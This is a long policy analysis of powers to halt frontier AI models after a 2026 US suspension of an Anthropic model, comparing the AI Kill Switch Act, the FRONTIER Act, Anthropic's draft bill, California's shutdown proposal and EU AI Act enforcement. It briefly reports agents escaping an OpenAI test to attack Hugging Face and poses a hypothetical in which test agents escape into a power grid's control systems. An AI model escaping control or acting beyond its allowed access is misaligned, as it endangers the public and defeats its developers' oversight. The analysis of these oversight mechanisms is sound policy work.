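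There is also evidence against retaliation. Lutnick lifted the controls after eighteen days, Sacks said the administration valued Anthropic's abilities, and officials soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well. Conner, a strong critic, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials sent the letter because of secret evidence or as retaliation, and future developers may conclude that it is safest not to quarrel with the government about anything.

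Londoño (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that an unclear power to sanction AI companies puts constitutionally protected speech at risk. People use models to write, argue and look things up, so whoever controls a model's release could demand changes to its answers as a condition of release. Conner fears that an administration might do this in secret, and cites Trump's earlier executive order against "woke AI". The conditions made public in June concerned security, not opinions. Still, Legion Legaltech argues in its lawsuit that the order restricted informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from some government controls.

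The policy writer Dean Ball criticized the order in posts collected by TheZvi, finding it baffling that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would stop Britons from using the best American models. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) imagines a country with a large drug industry but no drug regulator, where officials boast that they don't license medicines. If a company then issued a warning about its own product, the government would have to invent its rules in the middle of a crisis, much as Washington did in June. The Free Press reports that Ball was joining OpenAI at about this time. OpenAI had its own reasons to dislike the precedent, but Ball's point about chips doesn't depend on who employs him.

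### The case for acting fast

A government that waits for a hearing before suspending a model may act too late. Anthropic had made Fable available to a very large number of people, and an attacker who learned of a serious jailbreak could have used it that night. Publishing the evidence first would have shown attackers where to look. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and an official who holds that view won't want to delay action for two weeks of legal consultation.

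The arithmetic behind society's 5 per cent threshold also supports speed. If a three-day suspension costs society only $1bn instead of $50bn, and the same $1,000bn harm could happen within those three days, a risk of 0.1 per cent is enough to justify the suspension. A short halt can therefore be right on much weaker evidence than a long one would need.

The case for speed gets weaker each day a halt lasts, because the harm accumulates while testers learn whether the alarm was real. This halt harmed security, since allies and companies lost tools they had been using to defend themselves. European lawmakers took it as a reason to depend less on American AI, which could leave Washington with less control over the models foreigners use. The case for speed supports what Lutnick did on the first evening much better than it supports keeping Fable off the market until 30 June on his own authority.

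### Checks that leave the halt in place

Giving Anthropic a right to refuse the suspension would have left Fable on sale throughout the dispute, even if the danger had been real. Other checks could have limited Lutnick without letting Anthropic keep the model running.

One is a published test for when to act, applied to every model with the same abilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have begun drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can find them. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion. The government could use such a scale but shouldn't leave the drafting to developers, who would have an interest in setting the threshold for action too high.

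Commerce could have given useful reasons without making them public, by sending Anthropic written evidence within a day or two and showing any classified material to a judge or a panel with security clearance. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override, while still letting the executive restrict a model temporarily. An appeal of this kind doesn't restore the veto if the model stays off until the appeal ends.

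A time limit would deal with the opposite danger, that a temporary halt continues because nobody has to defend it. Suppose one official can halt a release for a week, but only an independent panel can extend the halt. If the official is right nine times in ten, 10 per cent of harmless releases are halted for up to a week. If the panel has five members, each as accurate as the official, and needs three votes to extend a halt, fewer than one harmless release in a thousand is halted for longer. About 89 per cent of the releases that warrant a halt remain stopped, compared with 90 per cent if the official decides alone. These figures assume that the panel's errors are independent of the official's, so the panel would need its own access to the model and its own testers. The week should also be paused if the developer withholds information, because otherwise the developer could wait for the halt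 to expire.

The same panel could limit what an official may ask for in return for lifting a halt. The conditions should address the danger that caused the halt. In June, an official could have asked for the new classifier and perhaps faster reports of jailbreaks, but would have needed a separate legal basis to request computing power or a say over future releases. Bills in Congress would replace the improvised power with a statutory one. In his June essay, Amodei had asked for such a power to rest on outside assessments and include "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

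## Proposals in Congress and California for a power to order a halt

Two bills in Congress and a draft bill by Anthropic would each create an express power to halt a frontier model, and a report to California's governor recommends one. On 1 December 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) were in House committees, and Anthropic had shown its draft privately to members of Congress. State legislators could not introduce a bill based on the California report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, until 7 December. California has already enacted two related laws, SB 53 and SB 813, but neither lets the state order a halt.

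None of the proposals gives a developer a written veto, but they differ in how soon a halt could begin and how much work it could cover.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | California report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Department of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request | State officials, if the developer can't or won't act |
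| On what evidence | A covered incident, such as a loss of control | An imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary view at first and a written finding later | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control |
| What work it covers | Systems offered to third parties | Development, deployment and internal use | Release and use; training is unclear | Training, autonomous agents and access to models |
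| What happens during an appeal | No rule reported | The halt continues unless a court suspends it | Work continues until the judge first rules; no rule reported for later appeals | The halt continues unless a court suspends it |
| Who lifts it | No rule reported | The Secretary; otherwise it expires after 45 or 90 days | No rule reported | The state, once the imminent danger has passed |

The federal proposals will be hard to pass into law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto a bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin notes that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could attract that much support, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter chip export controls. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities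 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also finds interest in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

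Under the bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), a company would have 15 days to report an incident to DHS, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. DHS would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, but it wouldn't need their agreement.

The bill covers a system only if the computing needed to train it costs more than $100m at US cloud prices and, where an operator offers the system to others, that operator earned at least $500m from it in the previous year. Using cloud prices presumably stops a developer that owns its chips from claiming a lower figure.

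The revenue test exempts small companies, but it may also exempt new models. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government suspended it in June, so it had no revenue from the previous year. Unless the rules treat a company's successive models as one system, DHS would have had to wait for Fable's sales to build up before acting. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules on coverage and could perhaps close this gap.

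The bill has a bigger gap for tests of unreleased models. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and a covered system must be one that the company offers to third parties. The bill might therefore not cover the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors were responding to, because the attack began in a structured test and the agents ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released.

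DHS could argue that a break-in at another company is no longer part of a test, wherever it began, and that the agents also used a released GPT model. But a developer could reasonably dispute both points, and the developer decides what to call a test and when to release a model.

Some exemption makes sense because evaluators try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a developer that risked a shutdown every time they succeeded might test less. Exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would protect honest testing without covering an escape.

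A company that failed to maintain a kill switch would pay up to $2m a day, and one that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20m a day. The fine alone is too small to make a frontier developer stop. In the earlier example, halting cost the developer $10bn. At $20m a day, the fines would take 500 days to reach that amount, which is longer than many training runs. A company that defied an order would also risk its reputation and further legal action, so few would do so openly.

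### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is sponsored mainly by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The section has no revenue test, so it would cover even a model that nobody outside the company had used.

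A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or escapes its developer's control. It also covers those in which the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

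The bill excludes risks from information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose model). So Anthropic could not have used this exclusion in June by showing that eight other models produced the same exploit. It might have done better under the rule on weapons, which covers only help that isn't publicly available.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which on its face gives the Secretary a good deal of room. Those words describe the risk rather than the harm, so a model that might help build a weapon next year arguably poses a present risk today. A court could read the phrase more narrowly.

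The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two orders the Secretary can use to halt a model. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can extend it only by making a new finding. If a final order immediately followed a provisional one, a model could stay off for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding to extend the halt.

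An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any model the developer makes by modifying the halted one, so the company couldn't evade it by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it. The Secretary may choose to stop only part of the work, for instance by cutting off certain users or requiring a particular safeguard.

The developer can ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and from there to the appeals court. The halt stays in force during this process unless the order expires, the Secretary lifts it, or a successful challenge suspends or overturns it. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary has to lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.

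These are most of the checks that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic lacked. They might not have shortened the eighteen-day suspension, which would fit easily within one provisional order. But the government would have had to tell Anthropic why it had to stop and what it had to do. Anthropic could also have complained to a judge if the government then asked for computing power unrelated to the danger.

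The bill would leave the power with the Secretary, who used it in June. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would appoint that person and could ignore the advice. Section 8 of the bill would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That may not prevent another export-control letter, since officials could cite a different ground, such as military use by a foreign power.

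Each violation of an order would cost up to $10m per day, half the maximum in the Kill Switch Act. PolicyRisk notes that wilful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison. Prison is probably the better deterrent, because an executive can't treat it as a business cost.

The bill has moved slowly. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and to have a committee take up the bill in September. That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

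Trahan then began to rewrite the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements for AI companies. According to a summary she released on 19 November, the new version would let states keep stricter laws and override only weaker ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build more AI. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Neither account mentions a change to the halt clause, and Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that Trahan had not yet published the new text.

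### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had been showing lawmakers the company's own bill. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

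Even then, the Commerce Department could not stop the model on its own and would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The draft forbids every other department, agency and officer to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Involving a judge would address some of the complaints about June. Federal judges serve for life, so neither the president nor a developer can remove one for an unwelcome decision, and they have no product to protect. They are also much less likely than a cabinet secretary to punish a company for a quarrel with the Pentagon. But they know little about AI and depend on what the two sides tell them, and the developer will usually know more than the Commerce Department.

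Requiring two approvals also makes both warranted and unwarranted halts less likely. Suppose Commerce and the judge are each right nine times in ten and err independently. Commerce alone would order 90 per cent of warranted halts and 10 per cent of unwarranted ones. If both must agree, those figures fall to 81 per cent and 1 per cent.

The FRONTIER Act would produce the same figures if the developer always appealed and the court reconsidered the whole case. But the Act keeps the model off until the court rules, while Anthropic's draft leaves it on. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day when necessary, so the delay might be short. However, a developer facing a technical and partly secret case has good reason to ask for more time.

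The proposal may also leave nobody able to halt training. The power covers a model's "release or use", according to the press reports, while the ban on action by other officials also covers development. If the final text kept that difference, it could remove existing powers over training without giving them to the judge.

### What it means that Anthropic wrote the threshold

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes two criticisms, that the threshold is high and that a company the law would regulate wrote the bill. California's SB 53 already uses the same figures, $1bn and 50 people, and so does the FRONTIER Act. This overlap makes it hard to argue that Anthropic set the figures to suit itself, although a company that wanted a lenient threshold would also be safest choosing one that legislators had already chosen.

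The figures may not be very high. In the earlier example a long halt cost society $50bn, so stopping for that long to avoid $1bn of damage would be a mistake even if the damage were certain. The requirement that the risk be imminent is harder to meet. A training run may produce a dangerous model months later, and a company may gradually hand more of its research to AI without disaster being close at any single moment. By the time a judge could call such a risk imminent, stopping might do little good.

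Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the draft's other terms than in its figures. The draft's list of causes is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's and, as reported, leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. The draft puts a judge between the government and a halt order, and it would rule out the kind of order under which Anthropic had lost its two newest products four months earlier. It would also override some state laws, including California's, on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so whether it has changed its position depends on whether this draft is strong.

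An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft follows the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, and would give government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The spokesperson said developers would also have to test their models, be open about the results and accept independent evaluation. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Anthropic would be among them, so the rules it proposes would also apply to itself.

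Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said that Anthropic had done more than other frontier labs. He also considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both judgments seem right. Anthropic's draft would take away the company's final say over its own releases, which no voluntary pledge has done. But the company would give up less than the House bill requires, and a lobbyist could use the draft to persuade Congress to settle for less.

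Companies often draft laws, and members of Congress can change those drafts. A company's draft matters most when nobody else working on the bill understands the technical terms, and a phrase such as "imminent enumerated risk", the draft's name for a risk that meets the test, goes unexamined.

### California's laws and the November report

California tried to require a kill switch two years before Lieu did. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer, before training a model, to build in the ability to shut it down promptly and fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* attributes the veto to his concern about regulating too early.

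California's SB 53, which was signed in 2025 and took effect in 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. According to the California Legislature's digest, the attorney general can enforce the law through civil penalties. The state can therefore fine a developer for failing to report a dangerous model, but it can't use the report to order the model shut down.

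In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that check AI models for safety. The system isn't running yet, and California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom issued on 18 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. In the order he also asked the agency whether frontier models should have a kill switch and whether developers should have to let evaluators work inside their labs.

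The agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report it wrote with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's main recommendations, including state safety standards, mandatory independent testing at every stage from training onwards, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

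UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, describes how the shutdown power would work. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. Their order would take effect at once and stay in force during court review, although the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that would remove the threat, and they would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each case.

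A least-restrictive rule protects a developer from an official who shuts down a whole product over a fault in one feature. But it also means the developer can always dispute an order by suggesting a smaller remedy, such as blocking one of a misbehaving agent's tools, and officials won't know whether that works until they have tried it. The recommendation handles this well by keeping the order in force during the dispute.

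The state would intervene only if a developer was unable or unwilling to contain a grave danger, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic account of the report. Companies would have to prepare plans with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access, and independent bodies would test the plans regularly. But according to the report, nobody can easily disable a model already running on servers outside the developer's control.

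Letting the company act first makes sense because it can respond within minutes. But a company that promises a repair is neither unable nor unwilling to act, so it can gain time by promising one. OpenAI's repair in July didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The effect of the Californian proposal would depend largely on whether officials had to accept such a repair until it failed. Setting a short deadline for the repair, and then requiring an evaluator to confirm it, would solve most of the problem.

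The California proposal would also let the government limit the use of AI to design more AI, a gradual danger that an emergency power is poorly suited to address. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters. Anthropic welcomed the report in general terms but did not endorse the shutdown power.

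Congress could still weaken whatever California passes. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties, but its list of barred measures doesn't mention state shutdown orders. California might then keep the power to stop a model but lose much of the information it would need to decide when to use that power.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

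All three proposals that use outside evaluators rely on them to report dangers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft has the same deadline, starting when the evaluator completes its assessment. California's proposal would have evaluators give the state their unredacted findings. If evaluators are too lenient, an official with a strong legal power may never learn of a reason to use it.

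Anthropic's draft lets developers pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but evaluators may still hope to be hired again. Suppose a developer pays a fixed $5m for an assessment every six months. An evaluator that expected to stay for five years could lose up to $50m if a harsh report made the developer switch to another evaluator. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the labs, according to CalMatters. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it still depends on developers for access.

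As far as press reports show, the FRONTIER Act handles this problem better than Anthropic's draft but doesn't remove it. Only the largest developers, those with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed evaluator, and each would choose its own. The Under Secretary would license only organisations independent of the AI industry, and could order an extra assessment at any time. Evaluators would send their reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get the findings softened first.

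An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which gives it a reason to be strict. The bill also protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection may be needed to attract enough evaluators, but it leaves a lenient one with little to fear except losing its licence, perhaps only after a disaster.

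California's report goes further and suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators. The developer could still pay, but it couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with more work or drop a strict one. Who chooses the evaluator matters more here than who pays. In the example above, an evaluator assigned by the state would receive the same $5m from the developer, but the $50m would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

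If the state assigned evaluators, they might try to please state officials instead, and officials may prefer alarming reports because they expect to be blamed if they miss a disaster. Officials could also send a hostile evaluator to a company they disliked. Choosing evaluators at random from the qualified organisations would prevent most of this, provided there were enough of them. The report also proposes a surcharge on evaluation fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This surcharge would give the state a small financial interest in expensive evaluations.

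### The same incident under each proposal

Suppose a large developer spends $400m on computing to train a model and tests the model's hacking skills before release. On 1 March agents running on the model escape from the test and enter the control systems of an electricity company. They haven't caused a blackout, but they could cut off power to several hospitals, which might kill more than 50 people. The developer notices on 4 March, closes the hole in its network and continues training. On 6 March its outside evaluator completes an assessment and concludes that the model could easily escape again.

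The Kill Switch Act would probably not stop the model, because the agents escaped during structured testing and the developer had never offered the model to anyone. If the same thing had happened with an established product that a customer was using, the developer could have waited until 19 March to report it, assuming the 15 days ran from discovery. DHS could have ordered a shutdown after that, or perhaps earlier if the electricity company had raised the alarm.

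Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the loss of control by 7 March, and the evaluator would have to alert the Secretary by 9 March. The Secretary could order a halt on 7 March without notice, and training would stop as soon as the developer received the order. A provisional order issued that day would expire on 21 April. But the Secretary wouldn't have to act, and might decide that the developer had already solved the problem.

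Anthropic's draft would give the evaluator until 9 March to tell Commerce. If Commerce went to court that day and the judge agreed two days later, the model would stop on 11 March, provided that "use" includes a company's use of its own unreleased model. If it doesn't, the developer could keep running the model internally.

California's proposals would lead to the earliest order, because they would require a report within 24 hours of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would hear by 5 March and could order a halt immediately. But the developer would reply that it had already fixed the vulnerability, and officials would have to decide whether that was enough before they received the evaluator's conclusion. The least restrictive remedy might be to disconnect the agents while training continued.

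If the evaluator were instead wrong and the repair had worked, the FRONTIER Act could keep a harmless model off for weeks while the developer sought a hearing. Anthropic's draft would do better in this case because a judge might refuse the request before the model was turned off.

Under the law in force on 1 December 2026, the developer would at most have to send California a report within 15 days, and no state official could order it to stop. The Commerce Department could try sending another export-control letter, but the developer's American staff could keep training the model.

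## Developer influence without a veto under the EU AI Act

The European Union already has much of the power that legislators in Washington and Sacramento were still debating in December 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission doesn't need the developer's consent. It also doesn't need a judge's prior approval, which Anthropic's draft would require. But developers get several chances to change the Commission's mind, and they had a say in the code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act.

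The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly those that match the most advanced models in capability. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. It may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument.

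### From an alert to a recall

Suppose a Californian developer sells such a model in Europe, and scientists suspect that it can help attackers break into power grids. The European Commission has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to watch for such dangers. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The developer has no vote on whether to send the alert. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

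The Commission can also act without an alert. Companies that build products on the model can complain to the AI Office, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a new tool for whistleblowers. But an alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act.

The Commission's usual next step would be to demand documents under Article 91. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, but doesn't need the board's consent.

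Access to the model is much less of an obstacle under the Act than in the voluntary American arrangements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which set the procedural rules in July, lets the Commission demand the model's weights and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so the company can't watch what the testers try. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas a developer that refused the Commission's testers would be breaking the law.

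The Commission also chooses the experts. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. The developer may object that an expert isn't independent, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection is plainly right. The Commission can hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedure, so it presumably pays them too.

Finally, Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where "necessary and appropriate", and the article doesn't expressly require an evaluation before that request.

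Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request, so the word "request" is misleading. The maximum fine is €15m or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50bn in turnover, that is $1.5bn. The developer in the earlier example lost $10bn by halting, but a European measure stops sales only in Europe. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the loss, obeying would cost $2bn, which is still more than the maximum fine. The Commission could presumably fine the developer again if it kept refusing.

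### Which objections delay a measure

A developer can try to avoid or reverse a restriction in four main ways:

| The developer's say | What it depends on | Delay to a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue with the AI Office | The AI Office choosing to open one | As long as the AI Office lets it last |
| Commitments to reduce the risk | The Commission accepting them | None, unless the Commission holds off to consider them |
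| A hearing | A legal right | At least ten working days, or none in an emergency |
| Review by the EU's court | A legal right | None, unless the court suspends the measure |

Developers' right to a hearing comes from product safety law. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives them the rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Before imposing a measure, the Commission must state its exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it can impose the measure first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. These rules would have addressed one of Anthropic's main complaints about Lutnick's letter, but would not have kept Fable on the market.

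The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures that keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission needs an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary (*prima facie*) finding that the developer has broken the Act. Serious danger will often suggest a breach, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal. A developer might also challenge the power itself, because the articles under which the Commission made the rules authorise it to regulate evaluations and the procedure for fines, and neither mentions emergency bans.

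*Recital 169* (Mishcon de Reya), one of the explanatory notes that open the Act, confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under it. Suing doesn't suspend a decision, but Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the court do so if circumstances require. The court doesn't usually treat financial loss alone as sufficient reason. A model stays on sale while the Commission investigates and, outside an emergency, while it hears the developer. Once the Commission orders the model withdrawn, it stays off the market during the court case unless the court suspends the order.

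Imposing a fine takes longer than imposing a restriction, but doesn't delay the restriction. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The court can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Structured dialogue is more likely to cause a long delay. Articles 91 to 93 allow a dialogue before each step and set no deadline for ending it. During the dialogue before a measure, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments. The Commission may make these legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This could be the best outcome if the developer has a good fix, and the Commission can reopen the fine proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments. But a developer that keeps improving its offer may keep its model on sale for months. This isn't a veto, because the delay lasts only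 as long as officials are willing to wait, though it might feel like one if they dislike confrontation.

Nobody can force the Commission to act, and Article 93 sets no test for lifting a restriction and no expiry date. The Commission imposes the halt and decides when to end it, much as Lutnick did, but unlike him it must give its grounds and defend them before a court whose judges it didn't appoint.

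That court matters because the Commission has interests of its own. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes an already tense relationship between the big American AI companies and a Commission that wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology. European developers such as Mistral would gain customers if the Commission withdrew an American rival's model. But the withdrawal would hurt European businesses that use the model, and they would complain loudly.

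### Training and internal use

The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model applies to its availability on the market, not to its training, which the Act mostly does not regulate. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer sells it or puts it into service. Apollo Research takes this to include the model's main training and the later techniques that improve it.

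Developers who intend to sell a model with systemic risk must manage its risks throughout its life, including during training. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If a company trained a dangerous model and then sold it in Europe, the Commission could punish the company for its earlier failures, but it would have found it much harder to stop the training while it was happening.

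It is disputed whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only inside the company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the question open but makes a plausible argument that it does. The law treats a model as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The law makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from that exception.

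The main counter-argument relies on another exception, for models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company whose model helps design the next one could call that research. Pistillo thinks the exception is narrower and compares it to EU chemicals law, which separates scientific research from product development. That law defines scientific research as controlled experiments using less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a company running thousands of AI agents to build its next product wouldn't qualify. But a developer could also point out that it uses the model only in California and has put nothing into service in Europe.

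The Commission probably couldn't have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, even if its enforcement powers had begun a month earlier. Article 2(8) exempts tests of unreleased models from the Act, and taking the released GPT model off the European market wouldn't have ended a test inside OpenAI.

### How the Code of Practice came about

The Act's duties are broad. For example, a developer must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

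Thirteen independent experts selected by the AI Office wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About a thousand participants commented on their drafts, including AI companies, smaller businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Companies that train general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs because the Code would apply to them. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text was more than two months late; CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that they submitted it on 10 July 2025.

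The clearest change between drafts was in which risks every signatory had to examine. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The March draft moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider and kept four on the main list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Under the final text, signatories must examine those four and look for others, including threats to fundamental rights. They must also get independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, unless the model is no riskier than a similar one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

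Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that the separate workshops gave AI companies privileged access and so weakened the Code. The treatment of discrimination fits their complaint, since civil society groups had fought to keep it on the main list. But some safety researchers also wanted the Code to concentrate on catastrophes, and the drafts alone don't show whose comments persuaded the chairs. The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator looks more like a concession to industry, though there were few qualified evaluators in 2025.

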